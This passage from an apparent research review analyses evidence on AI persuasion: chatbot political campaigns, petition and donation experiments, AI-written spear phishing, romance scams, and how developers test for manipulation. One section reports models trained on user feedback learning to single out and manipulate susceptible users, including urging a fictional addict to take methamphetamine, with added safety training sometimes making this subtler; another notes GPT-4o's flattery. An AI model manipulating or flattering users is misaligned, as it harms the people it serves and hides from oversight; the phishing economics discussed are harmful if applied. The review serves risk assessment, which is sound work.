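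If, for example, it costs $3 to get one person to talk to a chatbot and one conversation in 20 succeeds, each persuaded voter costs $60. Chen and colleagues' estimate, which Simon reports, is $48 to $75 with chatbots and $100 with traditional campaign methods. A campaign with $1 million could persuade 10,000 people with traditional methods, or between about 13,000 and 21,000 with chatbots. That gain is useful but much smaller than the price of generating text would suggest, because most of the money is spent on getting people's attention. The estimate assumes that the campaign can keep finding people willing to talk at the same price, and Chen and colleagues think traditional methods are currently easier to expand.

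Some campaigns in the 2026 midterms tried to start conversations by text message. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person almost always writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

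Most of the figures on how voters respond come from companies that sell the service. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10% of people reply and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both could be true if the firm texts each person several times or doesn't count a short reply as a conversation.

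Other figures are closer to 1%. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a group supporting Chris Taylor, a candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, hired the vendor Convos to message more than a million voters. The messages led to just over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the group chose voters it had identified as undecided, so the campaign involved targeting as well as persuasion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied.

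None of these figures measures whether anyone changed their mind. Taylor won by a large margin but might have done so without the texts. Even if one conversation in ten had won a vote, the texts would have brought in about 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the people messaged. People who reply to a political text from a stranger may also be unusual, since some are keen supporters and others just want to argue. The information a chatbot collects from voters may be as valuable to campaigns as the messages it sends.

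### How long the effect lasts

Voters who change their minds may change them back before they vote. In the Levers study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third remained after more than a month, so the two largest bodies of evidence are fairly consistent.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer in their study of expert persuaders. In September 2026 they asked 2,782 participants about the same policies again, five to ten months after the conversations. For these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be due to chance. AI's lead over humans had shrunk from more than five points to 1.5.

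The effect seems to decline steeply at first and then much more slowly. In the first month of the Levers study, it lost 60% of its size. If it kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but in the expert study, 14% was left after a median of ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts. We can't tell from an average whether everyone kept a little of the change or a few people kept all of it. The lasting part is also evidence that participants weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would remember what that was ten months later.

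On these figures, a conversation one month before an election is nearly three times as useful to an attacker as the same conversation ten months before. An attacker who starts early would have to talk to people again, and it is unknown whether a second conversation restores the full effect. Velez and colleagues provide little evidence on this. They found no clear growth in the effect over eight weeks of weekly surveys, and they cancelled a planned follow-up because the effect was already so small.

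### The missing evidence from real campaigns

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had a superhuman tool for persuasion, we would see its effects, and we don't. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms and lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that if AI had won over voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign governments have done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

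Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Volunteers give the chatbot their full attention, trust it by default and probably don't hold their views very strongly. The stealth experiment supports the point about attention particularly well, because people from the same pool changed their minds readily when the researchers arranged a conversation about UBI, but barely at all when left to use the chatbot as they liked.

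The evidence from the midterms is weaker. Most of the money went on ads, which aren't conversations, and the polls are too imprecise to detect effects of a realistic size. The hypothetical campaign that got 1% of an electorate to talk to its chatbot raised average support by only 0.04 points, far too little to detect when the polling error is four points. Polls taken after people had seen the ads would also already include much of the ads' effect, so even a large effect might not have made the election result differ from the polls.

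The record of influence operations has a different weakness, because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and those may be the clumsy ones. An operation that persuaded people without attracting attention would leave little for an outsider to count.

A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if someone would probably have found evidence if the claim were true. The midterms therefore count against the idea that AI can already swing national elections by several points, because effects that large would be hard to miss in races where only one side used it. They provide very little evidence about effects of a tenth of a point. The UK AI Security Institute, which co-ran the largest laboratory studies, describes the real-world impact as uncertain.

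In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) takes a middle position. Linch thinks we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity, but still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch's best guess is that AI falls between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional in persuasive ability, broadly defined to include building relationships and attracting attention.

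Linch also describes a case in which AI did better outside the laboratory. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In the University of Zurich's secret experiment on the forum, AI accounts reached about the 98th percentile for changing people's minds. The two studies measured different things, and the Zurich accounts used false identities. But the accounts were replying to people who wanted counterarguments and so reliably read the replies. This suggests that laboratory effects shrink in ordinary use mainly because people pay less attention, rather than because experiments are artificial.

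A close election, like large scale, makes every small effect matter more, so it is no reason to rank AI conversations above other ways of winning a few hundred votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, and Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close race. A good leaflet or rain on election day could matter too, and an attacker usually can't know in advance which race will be that close.

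Better evidence is obtainable, but the most obvious experiment would have to be very large. In that experiment, a campaign would text a random half of its list and use public records of who voted to compare turnout in the two halves. If 1% of the people texted reply, and one in ten of those votes when they otherwise wouldn't have, turnout rises by 0.1 points. An 80% chance of detecting that would require about four million people in each half, unless other data were used to reduce the noise.

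It would be much easier to randomise after people reply, giving half of them the persuasive chatbot and the other half one that only answers factual questions. With 10,000 conversations, as in Wisconsin, a campaign could detect a difference in turnout of about three points. Vendors may already have run such tests. NPR reports that their clients don't like to discuss the technology publicly, partly to keep their methods secret.

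## What changes when the aim is an action or a single victim?

Most of the large experiments on persuasive AI measured opinions, but people who misuse it often want an action, such as a signature, a payment or a password, sometimes from one particular person. Packing a conversation with facts is no longer the most effective mechanism when the aim is an action, and personal data matters more when the aim is to deceive a particular person.

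### Signing petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 adults in the UK, that tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support for one petition from 1 to 7, then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI was told to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about something unrelated, such as recycling.

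To sign the petition, participants then had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and submit the form. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026.

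The conversations changed actions more than opinions. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations. A rise of 19.7 percentage points in signing is at least 0.39 standard deviations (0.197 ÷ 0.5), because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.5.

The approaches that changed opinions most also weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was only 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. In both experiments, participants' ratings of how much they had learned correlated strongly with the effects on opinions (0.87 and 0.85) but weakly and negatively with the effects on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

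Letting the AI choose freely among the other seven strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, as in the Levers study, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points.

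Facts came last but still had about two thirds of the best strategy's effect, so they are of some use for getting people to act. The low correlations are also less informative than they look. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. The effects on signing spanned only 7.5 points, and each was uncertain by roughly three points either way, which would make a real relationship hard to detect.

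Comparing the prompts directly gives better evidence. In the first experiment, a prompt for facts about the issue had nearly three times the effect of other prompts on support for the petition (0.20 against 0.07 standard deviations), but about the same effect on signing (12 points against 13). An attacker who chose that prompt because it changed opinions more would have gained no extra signatures.

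### Converting opponents and mobilising sympathisers

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and prompting action are different tasks that succeed with different people. In an exploratory analysis, they found that the effect on opinions was concentrated among people who didn't already support the petition, and the effect on signing among people who did. Their checks suggest that the pattern isn't explained by supporters having little room to move further up the opinion scale.

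Suppose that in an experiment, an AI talks to Ann, who thinks the police should use facial recognition, and Ben, who thinks they shouldn't. The AI gives Ann many facts about error rates and wrongful arrests, and her support for a ban rises from 2 to 4 out of 7, but she still won't sign a petition for one. Ben's support is 6 before and after his conversation, but the AI gets him to sign the petition, which he would otherwise have ignored. More facts might have raised Ann's support further, whereas Ben already agreed and only needed prompting to sign.

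This changes whom an attacker should try to reach. Suppose a conversation raises the signing rate by 30 percentage points among sympathisers and 5 points among everyone else, and 40% of the population are sympathisers. Talking to people at random produces 15 extra signatures per 100 conversations (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5), and talking only to sympathisers produces 30. Targeting would double the yield, a far larger gain than tailoring achieved in the Levers study. The attacker would only need to know which side people are on, which is often clear from the pages they follow. Sympathisers are probably also more willing to start the conversation.

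However, signing a petition is free and takes a minute, and participants could do it straight after the conversation. An attacker who wants people to vote or join a riot needs them to act days later, when acting takes more effort or carries some risk. The researchers also paid everyone to take part, as in the Levers study. Signatures are still more valuable than they seem, because everyone who signed gave the organisation an email address and permission to use it. An attacker could therefore turn one successful conversation into many later chances to persuade.

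### Raising money for charity

Hackenburg and colleagues included a fundraising experiment in the study that pitted AI against debaters. They recruited 18 canvassers from the same British firm as before, which had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6 chatted by text with each participant, who had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

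These percentages are shares of the money, not of the people. AI persuaded somewhat more people to give anything than the canvassers did (a lead of 6.0 percentage points), but its larger advantage was that its donors gave more (12.9% of the bonus). The canvassers had to type instead of talk, and giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than setting up a monthly payment.

The AI in the donation experiment was instructed to provide information about what a gift achieves, such as what the charity can do with a small donation, rather than how serious the problem is. This is compatible with the petition study, which shows only that facts about an issue are a relatively poor way to prompt action. Facts about the results of acting may work better, but the evidence is thin. They were one of the eight strategies in the petition study and didn't make the top three, so they raised signing by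 between 16.2 and 20.6 points. The donation experiment tested no other AI strategy, so it can't show how they compare with others.

Participants' descriptions of the conversations don't settle the question either. They rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including several the AI hadn't been told to use. The gap was largest for helping people plan how to act. People who have just given money may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

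When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. That would matter to a charity hoping for regular donors, but much less to a fraudster, who can disappear after the first payment.

### Why fraud needs personal facts

An argument for a carbon tax can persuade someone without mentioning them, but the sender of a fraudulent message usually has to pretend to have some connection with the recipient, and the message is more plausible if it gets facts about the recipient right. Phishing uses such messages to get people to open a harmful link or give away a password, and spear phishing tailors them to one person.

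Barracuda Networks, which sells protection against spear phishing, has estimated that it makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. These figures don't isolate the effect of tailoring, because attackers who tailor their emails to one person are likely to be more skilled and to choose more valuable victims.

A field experiment gives a better estimate. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Some emails were generic and others used facts about the recipient from public web pages. Language models wrote some of each kind, and people wrote the rest. The links led to a page of advice about phishing.

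About half of the employees had no public information linked to their email address, so they could receive only generic emails. Employees with and without public information may differ in how readily they click, so the overall comparison is unfair. The researchers also sent generic emails to a random sample of employees with public information, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives clicks as a share of delivered emails, calculated from the paper's counts.

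| Email | All recipients | Recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Tailored, written by AI | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Tailored, written by a person | 24.2% | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report that tailoring by AI almost tripled the click rate. That is correct across all recipients, but among those with public information, tailoring raised the rate to about 1.5 times that of the generic AI email, or 1.8 times that of the two generic emails combined. The first difference is barely distinguishable from chance, because only 264 of them received the generic AI email.

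Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of personal detail. There were only two generic emails, a password warning and a staff survey, while the tailored ones covered subjects such as conferences and research collaborations. Some people may have clicked because the subject was more appealing. Still, the tailored emails raised the click rate by several percentage points over a baseline of 5 to 7%, which makes personal data far more valuable here than in political persuasion.

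The increase in clicks came from the personal detail. A person with the same information used it far better than the models did, but that person was an experienced security researcher who wrote only 100 emails, and the models were small open ones that ran on a single graphics card. Using AI to write the generic email didn't make people more likely to click, at least across all recipients. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) had similarly found that AI-written phishing emails at a university performed much like human-written ones.

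Automation made tailored emails cheaper. The researcher spent seven minutes on each one, whereas the automated ones cost about three cents each. If skilled labour costs $20 an hour, the researcher's emails cost about $9.60 per click and the automated ones about 29 cents. AI therefore helps attackers mainly by letting them tailor messages to thousands of people who weren't worth seven minutes each.

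Stronger models may also write as well as people do. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) describes an experiment with 101 people in which 54% clicked on tailored emails, whether AI or human experts wrote them, and 12% clicked on control emails. Each group had only about 25 people, so those rates are uncertain by around 20 points either way, and the equal rates for AI and experts may be due to chance. The paper also estimates that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

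We also can't tell from the gap between 12% and 54% how much personal detail contributed, because the emails differed in quality too. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier report with the same click rates, about 40% of people who received AI-written emails mentioned that personalization had made them trust the message more, while nobody in the control group did.

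### When more detail backfires

More personal data doesn't always make tailored emails more effective. In the German experiment, 12.7% of people with short profiles and 12.1% with medium ones clicked on the AI's tailored emails, but only 6.3% of people with long ones did. Czybik and colleagues found that the models reworded long profiles more freely and strayed from the specific facts, making the emails vaguer. People with a large public presence may also be warier, since strangers write to them more often. The results for generic emails are only weak evidence on whether they are warier, because fewer than 100 people in each group received each email.

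In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails that drew on one of four levels of information about them. The participants knew that the emails were simulated. When the emails drew only on the name of their workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. The figure was about 36% at the two middle levels and 43.0% when the emails also drew on their name, job, responsibilities, and a colleague and shared project.

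Errors had the opposite effect. One participant dismissed an email that mentioned lesson plans because their job didn't involve any, and others noticed requests that would normally come by phone or through another app. As with political messages, a wrong personal detail can be less convincing than no detail at all. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also found that AI-written emails rated as more personalised were rated as less suspicious, with a correlation of −0.49 across 35 emails. But personalisation may not be the cause, because people may rate a convincing email better on every measure.

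Detail also made people less likely to report an email. Combining two figures from Francia and colleagues implies that participants would have reported about 25% of the least detailed emails but only 16% of the most detailed. A single report can warn a whole company, so fewer reports might help an attacker as much as the extra clicks do. But these are survey answers, and people may behave differently with a full inbox and a deadline.

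### One victim or any victim

A single success may be enough in fraud, but that makes personal data important only if the attacker needs a particular victim. Among people about whom public information was available, the click rate was 6.8% for generic AI emails and 10.4% for tailored ones. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of n people clicks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the click rate.

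| People emailed | Chance of at least one click, generic | Same, tailored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 51% | 67% |
| 100 | 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

An attacker who can use any of 100 employees' accounts is almost certain to get at least one click with generic emails, so tailoring them barely raises that chance. (A click is only the first step in most attacks, and it may take several to get one stolen password.) If only the finance director can approve a payment, emailing the other 99 people doesn't help much. The attacker has to deceive the director, and facts about the director's work and colleagues can determine whether the attempt succeeds. The attacker may also get only one attempt before someone becomes suspicious, and can spend hours preparing it.

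Some frauds need trust that builds over weeks. In romance-baiting scams, someone poses as a potential partner online, gains the victim's affection and eventually asks for money. Many of the people who run these conversations are trafficking victims held in scam compounds. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested whether AI could do this work. For seven days, 22 people chatted with two conversation partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with a request from it, compared with 18% for the human.

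The difference is about ten people against four, so its size is very uncertain. The study is still a warning about automation, because a scammer with AI could keep up thousands of relationships without a compound full of workers. It is weaker evidence about stolen data, because victims reveal much of what a scammer would want to know over a week of friendly conversation.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

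In all these cases, a person chose the victim. A model could also learn to single out susceptible people without anyone intending it. Companies train their models on user feedback, such as a thumbs-up. If manipulation earns approval from some users and complaints from others, the policy that earns the most reward is to manipulate only the first group.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. In one conversation, a model encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week. Further safety training and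 filtering by another model helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

An average across users could easily miss such behaviour. Suppose a model shifts 2% of users by 40 points on a 100-point scale and has no effect on the rest. The average shift is 0.8 points (0.02 × 40). If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so it would probably not detect the shift. The small average effect of tailoring in the Levers study therefore can't rule out large effects on a few people.

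The users in the 2024 study were language models playing roles, and they may have signalled their weaknesses more clearly than real people do. A later case suggests that feedback from real users can also push a model towards pleasing them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. But GPT-4o flattered people generally, so the case isn't evidence that it had learned to pick out vulnerable users.

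### Assistants that remember

Personal data might also make an assistant more influential over time, as people come to trust an assistant that knows them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Tailored to you*. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. In one group, the chatbot started afresh each day. In another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and in a third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality.

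In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. Neither memory nor a profile sped this up. Participants noticed the tailoring, so a failure by the chatbot to use the information it had can't explain the result. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the growing closeness to repeated use. That is probably right, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the analysis included only people who completed all five days, so people who disliked the chatbot may have dropped out.

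The effects on reliance were mixed. After the last conversation, participants judged the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. People whose chatbot had memory or a profile accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (0.17 standard deviations), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance.

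Tailoring even made people less inclined to take the chatbot's advice at first. After the first conversation, the two tailored groups were 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations below the control group on this measure, though the gap narrowed later. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to tailor its answers may have been enough to cause the reaction.

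Five days is a short time, and this chatbot wasn't trying to exploit anyone. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes longer studies by the UK AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Attachment was strongest when the AI made moderate efforts to build a relationship. A company can adjust how much effort its AI makes without collecting any data about users.

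Memory did seem to lead people to reveal more. Personal disclosures per conversation rose by about 1.0 between the first and last days in the memory group, compared with about 0.6 in the control group. People in the memory group didn't report having shared more, so they may not have noticed. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory analysis, but the information would be useful to a fraudster. Someone who broke into an account on such a service could learn about family quarrels, money worries and travel plans that a web search probably wouldn't reveal.

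## Which capabilities should threat models and tests track?

AI companies can't test a new model for every possible misuse, so their safety policies list the dangerous abilities they will look for. Some companies rank manipulation with cyberattacks, while others leave it out. Most existing tests measure how a model affects one paid participant in a single conversation.

### What companies and governments track

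Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds protections. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings through its interactions with people, and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow. The additional harm is relative to a world without generative AI, so the threshold concerns uplift. Google DeepMind (2026), the company's AI lab, describes the threshold as a way to track misuse in direct interactions between people and AI. The definition fits any method of persuasion, from tailoring to dense argument, but assumes that people are already talking to the model.

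Google considers reach only after a model crosses the threshold. It then takes into account how widely it plans to release the model, because a small private release is less dangerous than a public one. But an attacker's reach also depends on the attacker's own accounts, money and audience, which no test of a model can measure.

In its first framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would instead handle through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

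These measures concern who uses a model and for what, which is reasonable if distribution matters more than persuasiveness. But they can't show whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one. The Levers study found that the version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor. OpenAI dropped the category a month after that release.

Anthropic took a similar position in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but judged that researchers didn't yet understand the capability well enough for the company to make commitments about it.

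The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes the opposite approach. Companies that sign it agree to assess their most capable models for four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed, so they have to consider manipulation even where their own policies don't set a threshold for it. The evidence supports the emphasis on personal data much better when the targets are individual decision-makers than when they are large populations.

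Other developers also test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it as a capability to assess, along with cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists persuasion and manipulation as one of five risks, which also include self-replication.

The UK AI Security Institute researches influence instead of setting a threshold for companies. Gausen, who works there, divides influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. This list is broader than Google's and would cover a romance scam. In June 2026 the institute published RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when people ask. Gausen argues that automated tests can show that a model writes persuasive-looking arguments, but that measuring how those arguments affect people with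 different beliefs and circumstances requires randomised trials.

### How Google tests for manipulation

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two tests. One counts how often the model uses manipulative techniques, based on the list by El-Sayed and colleagues. The other measures whether the model changes people's minds. Google recruited 610 people through Prolific. Some talked to the model, and the others read flashcards with common arguments. Google told the model to argue for a position and gave it a set of manipulative techniques it could use. It then compared how far the two groups' opinions moved and how willing each group was to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

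Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google found no significant difference in how much the two models influenced people. Both beat the flashcards on most measures. This suggests that a count of manipulative techniques doesn't predict persuasiveness well, but the test could have missed a moderate difference between the models. If each model talked to 421 people, and answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would let it detect smaller differences. For comparison, the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points.

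The instructions may also have failed to bring out the model's full ability. An attacker who had read the Levers study would tell the model to argue with facts or to mix several strategies. Google instead offered it techniques from a list that doesn't include information density.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) reported a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the level that would trigger an alert. This ratio compares the model with flashcards, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many people the flashcards persuaded. If they persuaded 20%, an odds ratio of 3.6 means that the model persuaded 47%. If they persuaded 2%, the model persuaded about 7%. The published figure is consistent with both results, although the first would worry an election official far more.

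In August, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its most generally capable models at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, had reached none of its thresholds. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has a much longer section on manipulation, with its own threat models and outside testing. But the report's evaluations of misuse safeguards cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, not manipulation.

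### A benchmark of political persuasion

Companies use different tests, so their results don't show whose model is the most persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies on the same task. In two experiments with 19,145 people in total, the models argued about a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers measured the share of people who took the model's side afterwards.

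In the first experiment, talking to a model raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the gain was 13.6 points for the models and an estimated 5.9 for a video that the team had tested in an earlier study. The comparison favours the models, since a typical conversation had seven turns and took much longer than watching a video. It also leaves out reach, and a video would persuade as many people as the chatbot if it reached 1.5 times as many on tuition, or 2.3 times as many on the minimum wage.

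In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The difference between Claude and Grok is probably real, but the differences between adjacent models could be due to chance. All the models were more persuasive when arguing for a policy than against it. Claude's effect was 26.2 points when arguing for and 11.8 when arguing against, so testing only one side could give a very misleading estimate of a model's persuasiveness. But people weren't randomly assigned to a side, so the difference between sides may come from the audiences and not the models.

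Chen and colleagues also tested the information prompt from the Levers study, with the same wording. This table shows its effect on each model.

| Model | Effect with plain prompt (pp) | Effect with information prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment, August 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| *Second experiment, November 2025* | | |
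| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged across models, the prompt made no reliable difference. But it nearly halved GPT-5's effect, and GPT-4.1's effect also dropped in a separate experiment, so this is unlikely to be a fluke. The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain because both were under one point in the first experiment.

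Chen and colleagues' results are the most serious challenge to the Levers finding that asking for facts makes models more persuasive. They also had GPT-5.2 rate how much each conversation relied on named sources and numbers, and those ratings were almost unrelated to changes in opinion. Suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive relationship with opinion change, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt. But the suggestions may not have caused the change, because a model may suggest actions mainly to people who have already been persuaded.

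The benchmark shows that a prompt that made 2024 models more persuasive can make a 2025 model less so, so a company that relies on one standard prompt may underestimate how persuasive its model is. The result doesn't refute the case for information density, because the researchers didn't count claims. A model can cite a source without making many claims, and a newer model may make many without being asked. In the second experiment, the model wrote 757 words in a typical conversation. The test that slowed AI to the pace of human debaters also used 2026 models, and it removed their whole advantage.

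### What these tests leave out

Google and Chen's team both paid people to take part, so neither can say how many would have talked to the model without being paid. That number can matter more than everything the tests measure. In the stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues, one arranged conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden arguments in ordinary use. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* suggests that the main risk may lie in the scale, speed and coordination of AI content rather than the persuasiveness of single messages. Chen and colleagues also name flooding social media as a channel they didn't test.

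Google measures actions such as donations and petition signing, but the headline figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro concerns beliefs. Chen and colleagues measured only opinions. Petition experiments by Hackenburg's team suggest that belief scores are a poor substitute for measuring action.

Another kind of test measures whether a model will try to persuade at all. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful ideas, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade. Yet when outside testers working for Google sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism, they reported few overtly harmful responses. Both results can be right, because the number of harmful responses depends on what the model is asked to do.

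A model's willingness to persuade is separate from its ability to do so. A model that refuses to recruit for terrorists may still argue very persuasively about taxes, and refusals offer little protection against ordinary political persuasion. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, only one conversation included a refusal.

### Comparing tailoring, information and reach

The yardstick lets us compare mechanisms directly. Suppose a campaign gets 1% of an electorate to talk to its chatbot, each conversation has the average Levers effect of 9.4pp, and 40% of the change lasts until the vote. The population shift is 0.01 × 9.4 × 0.4 = 0.038pp. The table shows how one change by the campaign would affect this shift.

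| Change | Multiplier | Population shift (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.038 |
| Give the model personal data | 9.83 ÷ 9.4 = 1.05 | 0.039 |
| Use an information prompt | 10.60 ÷ 8.34 = 1.27 | 0.048 |
| Reach twice as many people | 2 | 0.075 |

The doubled reach in the last row doesn't require a better model, because a campaign that pays for every conversation can double its reach by doubling its budget. Reach is more useful as a measure for comparing the other changes. Reaching 5% more people would match the effect of the personal data, and reaching 27% more would match the effect of the information prompt.

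The comparison also depends on the Levers results applying to the campaign's model and audience. For personal data, the 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64pp gives a narrow range of multipliers, from 1.02 to 1.07. The effect of the information prompt is much less predictable. The second experiment by Chen and colleagues implies a multiplier of 1.3 for Grok 4 and 0.54 for GPT-5. The multiplier for persuasion post-training also varies, from about 1.5 for the small Llama model in the Levers study to less than 1.1 for commercial models.

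Finally, the calculation treats reach, effect and durability as independent. It assumes that the extra people reached are as persuadable as the first ones, and that neither facts nor tailoring changes how many people stay in the conversation. If dense argument drove away 21% of the audience, the benefit of the information prompt would disappear (1.27 × 0.79 = 1.0). Conversely, if personal details in an opening text message raised the reply rate from 1% to 1.2%, tailoring would multiply the total by about 1.26 (1.2 × 1.05), nearly as much as the information prompt. Neither the Levers study nor the campaign vendors' figures show whether personal details raise reply rates.

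### Different aims need different mechanisms

The yardstick suits attackers who want to change the opinions of a large population. The next table also covers three other aims. "Strong" means a large experiment on real people tested the mechanism for that aim, even if the effect was small. "Weak" means the evidence is small, indirect or conflicting, and "absent" means there is no direct test to rely on.

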